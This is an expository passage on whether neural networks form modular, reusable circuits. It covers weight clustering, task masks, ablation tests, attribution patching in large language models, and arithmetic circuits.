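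L = I − D⁻¹A

where A holds the strength of the connection between every pair of units, D holds each unit's total strength, and I is the identity matrix. The 12 eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every unit 12 coordinates. Units with strong connections between them tend to get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups the units that lie close together.

Even random wiring can look clustered if some weights are much larger than others. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks too. The table gives averages for five networks of each kind. The first four rows are for networks trained on handwritten digits, and the last two are for VGG, a larger image classifier, trained on small photographs. "Pruned" means only 10% of the weights remained.

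| Network | Strength leaving a group | After shuffling | More clustered than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, dropout, pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, pruned | 67.8% | 30.0% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout, pruned | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |

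*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported almost no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with dropout and those trained without it. This fits Qian and colleagues' later finding that dropout can produce modules.

But these groups are far from separate, since even in the most clustered of the fully connected networks, about 70% of a group's connection strength goes to other groups. Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and each was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. In ResNet-50, though, the share of connection strength going to other groups was 34.4%, compared with 34.9% after shuffling. That difference is statistically reliable but probably too small to help interpret the network.

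Some of their other experiments suggest that a task with natural parts makes a network's wiring more clustered. In one task, the network saw two digits side by side and had to add them, wrapping round at 10, so it could process each digit separately before combining the results. In the pruned networks, the gap between the real and shuffled wiring was six percentage points on this task, compared with one point when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it.

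However, clusters also appeared when there was no rule to learn. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks trained without dropout memorized all the images, and after pruning they were about as clustered as networks that had learned to recognize digits. With 60,000 random images, too many to memorize, the pruned networks were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. So clusters seem to accompany learning in general, even when the network only memorizes individual examples.

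The starting weights also affect the n-cut. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags before training, multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6, and multiplied the other weights between hidden units by 0.6. After ordinary training and pruning, 48% of connection strength left a group, compared with 74% for the usual starting weights, and the networks were just as accurate. Evidently, gradient descent can find accurate networks with or without a low n-cut.

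### Whether the clusters have separate jobs

A cluster in the wiring is useful for interpretability only if its units do something together. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by removing one cluster's units from one layer. They compared the damage with the damage from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

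In every network tested this way, an unusually large number of clusters were important. But removing a typical cluster found from the weights did roughly one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and only about half as much in the VGG trained on small photographs.

Hod and colleagues also checked whether removing a cluster harmed recognition of some kinds of object more than others. The harm was usually more even than when they removed a random group of units, so the clusters were not modules for particular objects such as dogs or aeroplanes. But the units in a cluster did tend to respond to the same features of images. To measure this, the researchers used gradient descent to create an image that excited all the units in a cluster as strongly as possible. In VGG-16, clusters found from the weights responded about 10 to 15% more strongly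 to their own image than random groups did to theirs.

We would expect this if the clusters detected features that many classes share, as the edge detectors in *Zoom In* do. The effect is modest, though, and part of the evidence is nearly circular. Hod and colleagues found some of their clusters by grouping units whose activity rises and falls together, and such units should be easy to excite with a single image. In the VGG trained on small photographs, those clusters scored about twice as high as random groups, but clusters found from the weights scored about the same as them or lower.

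The closest recent equivalent for language models is Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which covers models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In a transformer, every component writes its output into a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and later components read from it. If W is the matrix through which one component writes and R is the matrix through which another reads, their coupling is

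C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C is high if the second component reads the same directions that the first one writes. For randomly oriented components, the average of C² is 1/d, where d is the length of the stream. GPT-2 small has a stream of 768 numbers, so a typical chance value of C is about 0.036.

Wang used these couplings to group GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The heads formed five communities with a Q of 0.283. One community contained all five known induction heads, which let the model copy something that appeared earlier in the text. Ablating that community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy this way. Wang had used only the weights to find the community, so the result is much stronger evidence of a functional part than a low n-cut is.

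The boundaries still don't match the known circuits. The same community contained two of the three main heads that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. So it combines parts of at least two circuits and leaves out part of one of them.

Wang also found that deleting just two directions from the residual stream destroyed between 82% and 96% of the copying ability in six models. This part is a shared channel rather than a group of heads, so a method that only sorts components into groups would miss it.

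Grouping methods can also be unstable because many start from random choices. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to run the algorithm 100 times on the same network and group the items that most often end up together.

### Finding the weights that a task needs

Csordás and colleagues started from the task instead of the wiring. They used the same method as in their experiment with two adders, which gives every frozen weight an on/off switch. Each switch is on with probability

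σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

where l is an adjustable number for that weight. At the start, every switch is on with a probability of 0.9. Training on one chosen task then pushes l down for the weights that the task doesn't need. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose switches are more likely to be on than off. The switches have to be fully on or off, because a mask that could rescale the weights might create a new computation instead of revealing an existing one.

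Csordás and colleagues used these masks to test whether networks specialise (use different weights for different functions) and whether they reuse weights for the same function.

To test specialisation, the researchers trained each network to add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped mostly in the first and last layers and much less in between. When they kept only the weights for addition and asked a feedforward network to multiply, it tended to add instead. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

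Reuse was much harder to find. A network can't use one adder for two sums at once, so Csordás and colleagues repeated the two-adder experiment with only one pair of numbers at a time. The recurrent network still had two adders. Deleting the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 4%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 96%.

The researchers then made reuse easier. They trained a network on a series of tasks that used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different order for each task. They gave the network a new first layer for every task, which could unscramble the pixels so that the later layers could stay the same, and they froze the weights that earlier tasks had used. New tasks still used mostly weights that earlier tasks hadn't used, until those ran out.

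However, the network shared much more in its later layers when the old weights' switches began with a probability of 0.88 and the unused weights' switches with 0.27, so reuse was possible. With plenty of free weights, these networks learned the same function again unless the experimenters biased them towards the old circuit. This fits poorly with the idea that training must reuse circuits because new ones are hard to find.

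Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is getting new inputs to an existing circuit in a form it can process. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry information also transform it, so information that arrives by two different routes is unlikely to have the same form. They suggest that attention, which controls where a transformer moves information from, might help.

### Removing half of a rule

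The adders had separate outputs, so training could reward each one separately. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) studied a harder case, in which training rewards the network only for combining the parts. The network must pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three of the images show a shape that is both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth does not. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn to recognize the combination as a whole.

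After training a network, Lepori and colleagues froze its weights and trained a mask to find a small subnetwork that checks only "inside". They then used two kinds of test question. In one, the odd image fails only because the shape isn't inside, and in the other, only because the shapes don't touch. If the network has separate parts, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" questions, and the rest of the network should do better on the "touching" questions.

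They ran this for 16 combinations of network, task and half-rule. The subnetworks showed the expected difference in all 16. After removal, the difference was statistically significant in only eight:

| Network | Rule | Halves that passed the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Inside and touching | Neither |
| ResNet-50 | Inside and number of shapes | Both |
| ResNet-50 | Touching and number of shapes | Touching |
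| Wide ResNet-50 | Inside and touching | Touching |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Inside and number of shapes | Neither |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Touching and number of shapes | Touching |
| BERT-Small | Subject and verb both singular, or both plural | Subject |
| BERT-Small | Pronoun such as "himself" matches its noun | Both |

The perfect score on the subnetwork test is weaker evidence than it seems. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown that a large random network contains many useful subnetworks, and when Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights, they could also find subnetworks that checked one half of a rule and not the other. But removing these subnetworks from a random ResNet-50 reduced it to guessing on both kinds of question, so the removal test is much more informative.

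Even that test may slightly favor the trained networks. For each half-rule, the researchers tried 24 settings of the mask-training method on the trained networks and kept the one that produced the largest difference after removal. They then used the same settings on the random networks, without a separate search.

Still, eight passes out of 16 is encouraging for the search argument, because nothing in the training rewarded separate parts. Lepori and colleagues also left out dropout and weight decay, so neither can explain the result. The parts were not always small, though. In the ResNet-50 networks, the subnetworks contained from about 0.4% to 42% of the weights that the mask could choose from, and the largest had about eight million weights.

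When BERT-Small was pretrained on ordinary text before learning the odd-one-out task, removing one half of a rule more reliably spared the other half. This may be because training on text already rewards a network for distinguishing singular from plural nouns and verbs, so the parts may have existed before the network had to combine them. Pretraining on images brought no clear benefit. It trained the network only to match altered copies of the same picture, which may do less to reward detecting contact and counting separately.

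### Modular wiring and separate jobs

Béna and Goodman found that modular wiring doesn't guarantee that the two halves of a network do separate jobs unless very few connections link them. In their later experiments, specialisation was weak when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one digit then helps predict the other. It was strongest when units and connections were scarce. When both halves received both digits, specialisation depended mainly on their size, and began when each half became too small to recognise both digits by itself.

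It's unclear how this carries over to language models, which have far more units but also far more to learn. Imposing clusters on a larger network doesn't seem to solve the problem. Rossigneux and Haroun report that enforcing clusterability reduced accuracy without giving the modules meaningful roles.

Conversely, a task can have clear parts that don't show in the network's wiring. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained small networks on logical functions with known structure. In one function, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the last two inputs. To measure how strongly a network connected an input to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. Networks with one hidden layer had clearly weaker connections between unrelated inputs and outputs than between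 related ones. Networks with two or three hidden layers didn't, although they had learned the function perfectly.

Another function computed three intermediate results, then used them to compute two more, which 16 outputs shared. A network with three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second could learn it. But when Patil and colleagues trained wider networks, the computation spread over nearly all the available units.

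They then pruned the networks step by step, retraining after each step, until the networks could no longer recover full accuracy. Removing connections separated the unrelated inputs and outputs and usually reduced the second hidden layer to the two shared units, but it did not reduce the first layer to the three units. Patil and colleagues suspect that the early rounds removed some connections from every unit, so that no unit had enough left to compute a result from all the inputs. Removing whole units first, and then connections, isolated the expected units in both layers.

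One method finds modules in a pruned network by grouping the units in each layer that feed into similar sets of later units, then merging strongly connected groups from different layers. It recovered the structure of many logical functions and of two tasks with handwritten digits, without being given the parts in advance.

This method is useful for discovering how a task divides into parts, but it doesn't show that the original network had those parts, because each round of retraining could change the computation. "Reuse" here also means that several later units use the same result. Patil and colleagues note that a network still has to learn an operation again to apply it to different inputs, which agrees with the experiments on adders.

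### Why the tests can disagree

Hod and colleagues found almost no clusters devoted to a single class in image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues, who trained masks on classifiers of small photographs, did find weights that mattered almost exclusively for one class. Removing the weights needed only for the "aeroplane" class made the network mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds, but hardly changed its accuracy on the other classes.

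Both results can be right, because one test removes units and the other removes weights. A unit that responds to blue might help the network recognize aeroplanes, birds and ships, but pass its signal on through different weights for each. Removing the unit would make the network worse at recognizing all three, while removing one of its weights might affect only aeroplanes. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, which several computations can share.

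Tests based on absolute weights can also indicate a connection where there is no effect. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ + x₃, another computes x₁ − x₃, and the output is half of their sum. The output equals x₁, so x₃ has no effect on it. But the two paths from x₃ to the output each have a strength of ½, as do the two paths from x₁. The path measure that Patil and colleagues used would therefore rate both inputs as equally important, whereas an experiment that changed x₃ would show no effect.

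A subnetwork can also be enough for a task without being necessary for it. If a network has two copies of a circuit, a mask may find only one, and removing that copy may do little damage because the other still works. If two circuits share their early layers, the mask for either circuit includes the shared layers, and removing them damages both. A network can therefore fail the removal test because it has spare copies or because it reuses its parts. Reuse matters for the search argument because a network that used one edge detector for both halves of a rule would be easier to interpret, but might appear less modular on this test.

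Different measures can give different results for the same network. In their 2021 experiments, Béna and Goodman used one measure that trains a mask to select 5% of the network's weights for recognizing one digit, then counts how many of those weights lie in the half that receives the digit. Specialisation by this measure increased substantially once Q passed about 0.4, while their other two measures began to rise only at much higher values of Q. The most useful weights for a digit may lie mostly in the half that receives it, even when enough information about the digit reaches the other half to affect its behavior.

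## Whether circuits are reused across tasks

If a network used the same circuits for many tasks, researchers would have to work out each circuit only once. The small networks that learned addition twice show that we can't assume such reuse, but they had only a few operations to learn and plenty of spare weights. Image classifiers and language models learn far more, so they may be more likely to reuse circuits.

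### Shared features in an image classifier

*Zoom In* did much to popularize the idea of reusable circuits. Its examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One unit in the network's later layers detects cars, using input from units that detect wheels and windows. It responds most strongly when the windows are above the wheels.

Curve detectors are a better example of reuse. Each one responds to curves in a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The next layer uses them to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, so they contribute to many classes. Olah's team tested their understanding of these units by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and their version behaved much like the original.

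But the same network contains near-copies of circuits. It detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways stay separate for three layers and inhibit each other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Someone who understands one pathway will quickly understand the other, but the network still has two circuits.

In these examples, several later units use the same result, whereas a shared adder would have to handle different inputs. InceptionV1 does apply each detector to every part of the image, but only because its designers built that in. *Zoom In* describes selected examples and calls its general claims speculative, so it doesn't show how much of the network consists of reusable circuits.

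### Two language tasks that use mostly the same heads

A transformer makes reuse easier. Every word enters by the same route, and an attention head can process a different task in each prompt.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, in which John gives a drink to someone. This task is called indirect object identification. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in the model, which works in three main steps:

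1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, starting at the output and working backwards. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced the signal one head sends to another part of the model with the signal it sends on a sentence with different names. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, that path matters. They also found backup heads that copy the name only when the usual mover heads are missing.

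Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same kind of circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a second task. The prompt for that task lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the colour of one of them.

The circuits for the two tasks contained 32 different heads, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. The name task also used three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which makes the word it attends to less likely. The colour task instead used three heads that carry information about the object in the question.

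Merullo and colleagues chose the tasks because they expected them to need similar steps, so 78% isn't an estimate for an average pair of tasks. They also examined a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only three of the 18 components in that task's circuit were also in the name circuit, and four were in the colour circuit.

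The most interesting evidence came from correcting the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

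That increase is limited evidence of reuse, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to produce it. Part of it came from the negative mover head, which by itself raised accuracy to 78.1% by making the wrong colours less likely. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads paid less attention to those colours, as expected from the name circuit. So the connection between the two groups of heads also works for colours. But the model wasn't using it successfully before the researchers intervened, so the experiment shows only that this part of the circuit can be reused.

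### How attribution patching works

Path patching takes a separate run for every component, which is impractical when the components are individual neurons in a large model. Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million neurons in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. Two studies from 2026 therefore used attribution patching, which estimates every neuron's importance at once.

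The method starts with two prompts that differ in one important way. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers then follow these steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is".
3. Calculate the slope of this measure for every neuron, meaning how much it would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes.
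4. Multiply each neuron's slope by the difference in its activity between the two prompts.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, combine the results, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

The score for one neuron and one pair is therefore

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × slope

If a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and its slope is 0.3, its score is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The score estimates how much the preference for "are" would fall if the neuron's activity on the first prompt were lowered to 0.5. A neuron gets a high score only if its activity differs between the prompts and affects the answer.

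The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes. Suppose the preference rises one-for-one with a neuron's activity until the activity reaches 1, then stays level. If the activity is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, replacing the 2 with the 0 would lower the preference by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

One remedy, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. If the neuron's activity at five such points is 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the slope is 1 at the first three and 0 at the others. The average slope is 0.6, so the score is 1.2, much closer to the true effect. Another variant, RelP, changes the backward pass, for example by treating the attention weights as constants.

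### 46 tasks in six large models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. According to neuroscience, each domain depends on a different network in the human brain.

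For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1%, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons kept for both by the number kept for at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

If each task has 2,000 important neurons, two tasks with an overlap of 12.9% share about 457 of them, and two with an overlap of 3.0% share about 117. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so even unrelated tasks share far more neurons than they would by chance.

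Han and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affect the answers. While the model did one task, they overwrote the neurons important for a different task with the values those neurons take on the alternative version of the problem it was solving, which has a different right answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

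| Domain of the overwritten neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. Many of these pairs are closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant.

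The type of ablation matters even more. Replacing neurons' values with those from the alternative problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this replacement reduced accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero reduced it by only 6.2 points. The domains still differed in the same direction, but the model mostly worked without these neurons. The large losses therefore don't show that the top 0.1% of neurons contains the whole circuit for a task.

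Two checks make it less likely that the pattern comes only from the wording of the prompts. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their texts gave at most 0.39. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks, and found a much weaker division, mostly between language and everything else.

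### Six tasks in five smaller models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same parts of each circuit matter in most examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others. They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

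They looked for circuits at two levels of detail. The parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks at the coarse level, and single neurons at the fine level. For each example, they kept the top 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that were kept for at least half of 1,000 examples.

The results at the two levels were almost opposite:

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
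|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's important parts that belong to the task circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same share, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same extra loss, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The first two rows give medians. The last two compare the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. With EAP-IG, removing another task's coarse circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they contained only a small fraction of the neurons that mattered in any one example.

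The circuit found for a task also depended on the method used to find it. At the coarse level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16. The methods agreed on the general pattern, but a list of parts from either one is weak evidence about exactly which parts a task uses.

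Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders in one model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Features were another candidate for the right size of part, but the results were close to those for neurons. On average, 17% of an example's important features belonged to the task circuit, compared with 9% for neurons in the same model and more than 90% for heads and blocks.

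In the name task, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that mattered in at least half of the examples, and the model still got every answer right. But removing the most important features for each individual sentence made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the features common to most sentences represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from sentence to sentence. Low recurrence therefore doesn't mean that the model uses a different procedure each time, since one procedure could involve different features for "Mary" and "Anna".

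### How far the two studies conflict

Han and colleagues conclude that language models are modular, while Li and Subramani doubt that circuits are stable and specific descriptions of tasks. Most of this conflict disappears when we compare results for the same kind of part.

Both studies found that unrelated tasks depend on mostly different neurons. In the smaller models, the overlap between two tasks' neuron circuits was at most 0.19, except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. This fits the finding from the large models that related tasks share more neurons.

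Han and colleagues didn't test heads or whole MLP blocks, so their study doesn't contradict the result that coarse circuits aren't specific. It even helps explain that result, because the neurons important for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers but differed between domains. Each MLP block in Llama-3.1-70B contains 28,672 neurons. Removing a whole block would damage several domains at once, even if each domain used its own neurons inside it.

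The studies also compared different things. Li and Subramani compared a task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks. Han and colleagues compared the neurons of related tasks with those of unrelated tasks, and never tested a task on its own neurons. Their comparison is a more direct test of sharing, because a network with a completely separate circuit for each task would pass the first test perfectly but show no difference on the second.

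The results on consistency are harder to compare because adding up scores can hide differences between examples. Suppose one neuron scores 100 on a single example and 0 on 99 others, while a second scores 0.5 on all 100. Their totals are 100 and 50, so Han and colleagues' method ranks the first neuron higher. But the first neuron matters in only 1% of the examples, so Li and Subramani would leave it out. The large models could therefore have clear differences between domains even if few neurons mattered in most examples of any one task.

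The threshold makes a difference too. As Han and colleagues included more neurons, the contrast between domains became weaker:

| Neurons included for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% of neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance can't explain most of the 10.2% overlap. The most important neurons are fairly specialised, while a much larger group of less important neurons is used in several domains. "Modular" reasonably describes the first group but not the whole computation.

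Finally, the models differ in size at least sixfold. Li and Subramani acknowledge that larger models might have room for circuits that are both stable and specific. Neither study can settle this, because nobody has yet applied the consistency test to the larger models in the same way. The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP is another reason to repeat the large study with a second method.

### Why two tasks might share a component

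When two tasks share a component, they may be using the same algorithm. The component may also do something that nearly every task needs, or it may look shared only because the researchers chose parts that are too large.

The case for a shared algorithm is strongest when researchers can predict what the component will do in the second task. The inhibition-head experiment is a good example, because the mover heads responded to the wrong colours much as they did to a repeated name. The task about years also makes it unlikely that most of the 25 shared heads are ones that every task needs. But that task relies mainly on MLP blocks, while the other comparison counted only attention heads, so a more similar control task would be more convincing.

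General-purpose components are easier to recognise by comparing many unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, and they examined the heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which contains nothing specific to the task. Another attended to digits in addition problems, to "true" and "false" in logic problems, and to names in the name task. This head probably gathers the important words for other parts of the model to process. The model does reuse it across tasks, but understanding it wouldn't tell us how the model adds.

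Tasks could also share circuits because their answers have the same format. Using RelP, Li and Subramani found a high overlap between the circuits for the colour question and the science questions, all of which are multiple-choice. In the larger study, seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks used the same prompt template, and Han and colleagues measured each neuron only at the last position before the answer. Some of the overlap among the physical reasoning tasks may therefore come from choosing between two labels in a familiar layout, although their checks on wording make this unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

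Circuits made of coarse components can overlap almost automatically. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. In the EAP-IG circuits, usually 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 20, an overlap of at least 77%. The high recurrence across examples has the same cause in this model. Overlap and recurrence would be just as high if every task used different neurons within the blocks.

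This can't be the whole explanation, because the other models' circuits also contained many attention heads. Some coarse components were also task-specific. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. Addition was the only task with such a clear result.

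Even a single attention head can do different things in different tasks. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output describes the task. They translated each head's output into the words it made most likely. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one head in Llama-3.1-8B produced words such as "cities". When the prompt asked which company makes a certain car, the same head produced "companies".

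Yang and colleagues compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of these attention heads. Copying the heads' average activity from either kind of prompt into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" raised the model's accuracy by a similar amount. Copying activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect.

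This is good evidence that the model represents a task in much the same way however the prompt presents it. It also shows why listing shared heads isn't enough. The head that produces "cities" and "companies" seems to have the same general role in both tasks, describing the kind of answer needed, but it sends a different signal in each. Understanding the head in one task therefore only partly explains it in the other.

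### What this implies about search cost

The search argument might lead us to expect reuse, because a network that already has a useful circuit could use it again instead of finding another. The overlap between related tasks fits this. But Han and colleagues and Li and Subramani mainly examined fully trained networks, and neither group varied how hard a circuit was to find.

Han and colleagues suggest interference as a different cause. If the same neurons handle grammar and physical reasoning, the two kinds of information can get mixed up, and training that improves one skill can damage the other. Separate neurons would reduce both problems. Like a connection cost, interference isn't a search cost, and Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation either.

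Li and Subramani followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured what share of each example's coarse circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of examples. This share was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens, then fell considerably. We might have expected it to rise if training steadily built the circuits for different tasks from a fixed set of parts. However, the model was close to guessing on most of the tasks for most of that time, so the early circuits may have had little to do with solving them.

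An experiment could test the effect of search cost directly by training networks on two tasks that need the same intermediate step, such as computing the parity of a set of hidden bits. Researchers would make that step harder to find by increasing the number of bits, while keeping network size and the amount of training on each task the same. If search cost causes reuse, networks that learn both tasks should share a circuit for the step more often as it gets harder. Researchers would also have to check that the shared circuit does the same calculation in both tasks, since overlap alone wouldn't show this.

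## Small pieces that are not reusable parts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked in four language models for a single procedure that adds any two numbers, like the one children learn. They instead found thousands of neurons that follow narrow rules. If training builds language models out of general parts, such a procedure ought to be one of them.

### Narrow rules for arithmetic

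Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama3-8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its output on a different problem. A few heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the network compute the answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

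In each of those 16 MLP blocks, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern, although a match required only a 60% overlap.

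Each neuron makes only a small contribution. Suppose one favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers from 130 to 160, and a third favours answers ending in 8. For 226 − 68, the right answer, 158, gets a boost from all three, and no other number gets more than two. On average, the prompts the model got wrong matched more of these neurons than the prompts it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer a slightly weaker total boost. The mistakes therefore don't seem to come from having too few matching neurons.

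Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, also splits addition between rules. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The second path relies on a feature that responds to 6 and 9 in either order, like an entry in a memorized table. Fifty-five such entries would cover every pair of final digits.

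The same entry is active in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the entry helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. So a rule that covers very few cases can still be reusable.

There is also evidence for a general adder. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models add numbers by a method like the one in the clock-arithmetic networks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one MLP block. The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

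Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases the model then answered with the expected sum, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the block left it at 86%. The copying experiment is much better evidence of reuse than a list of shared neurons, because an intermediate result from one task works in another.

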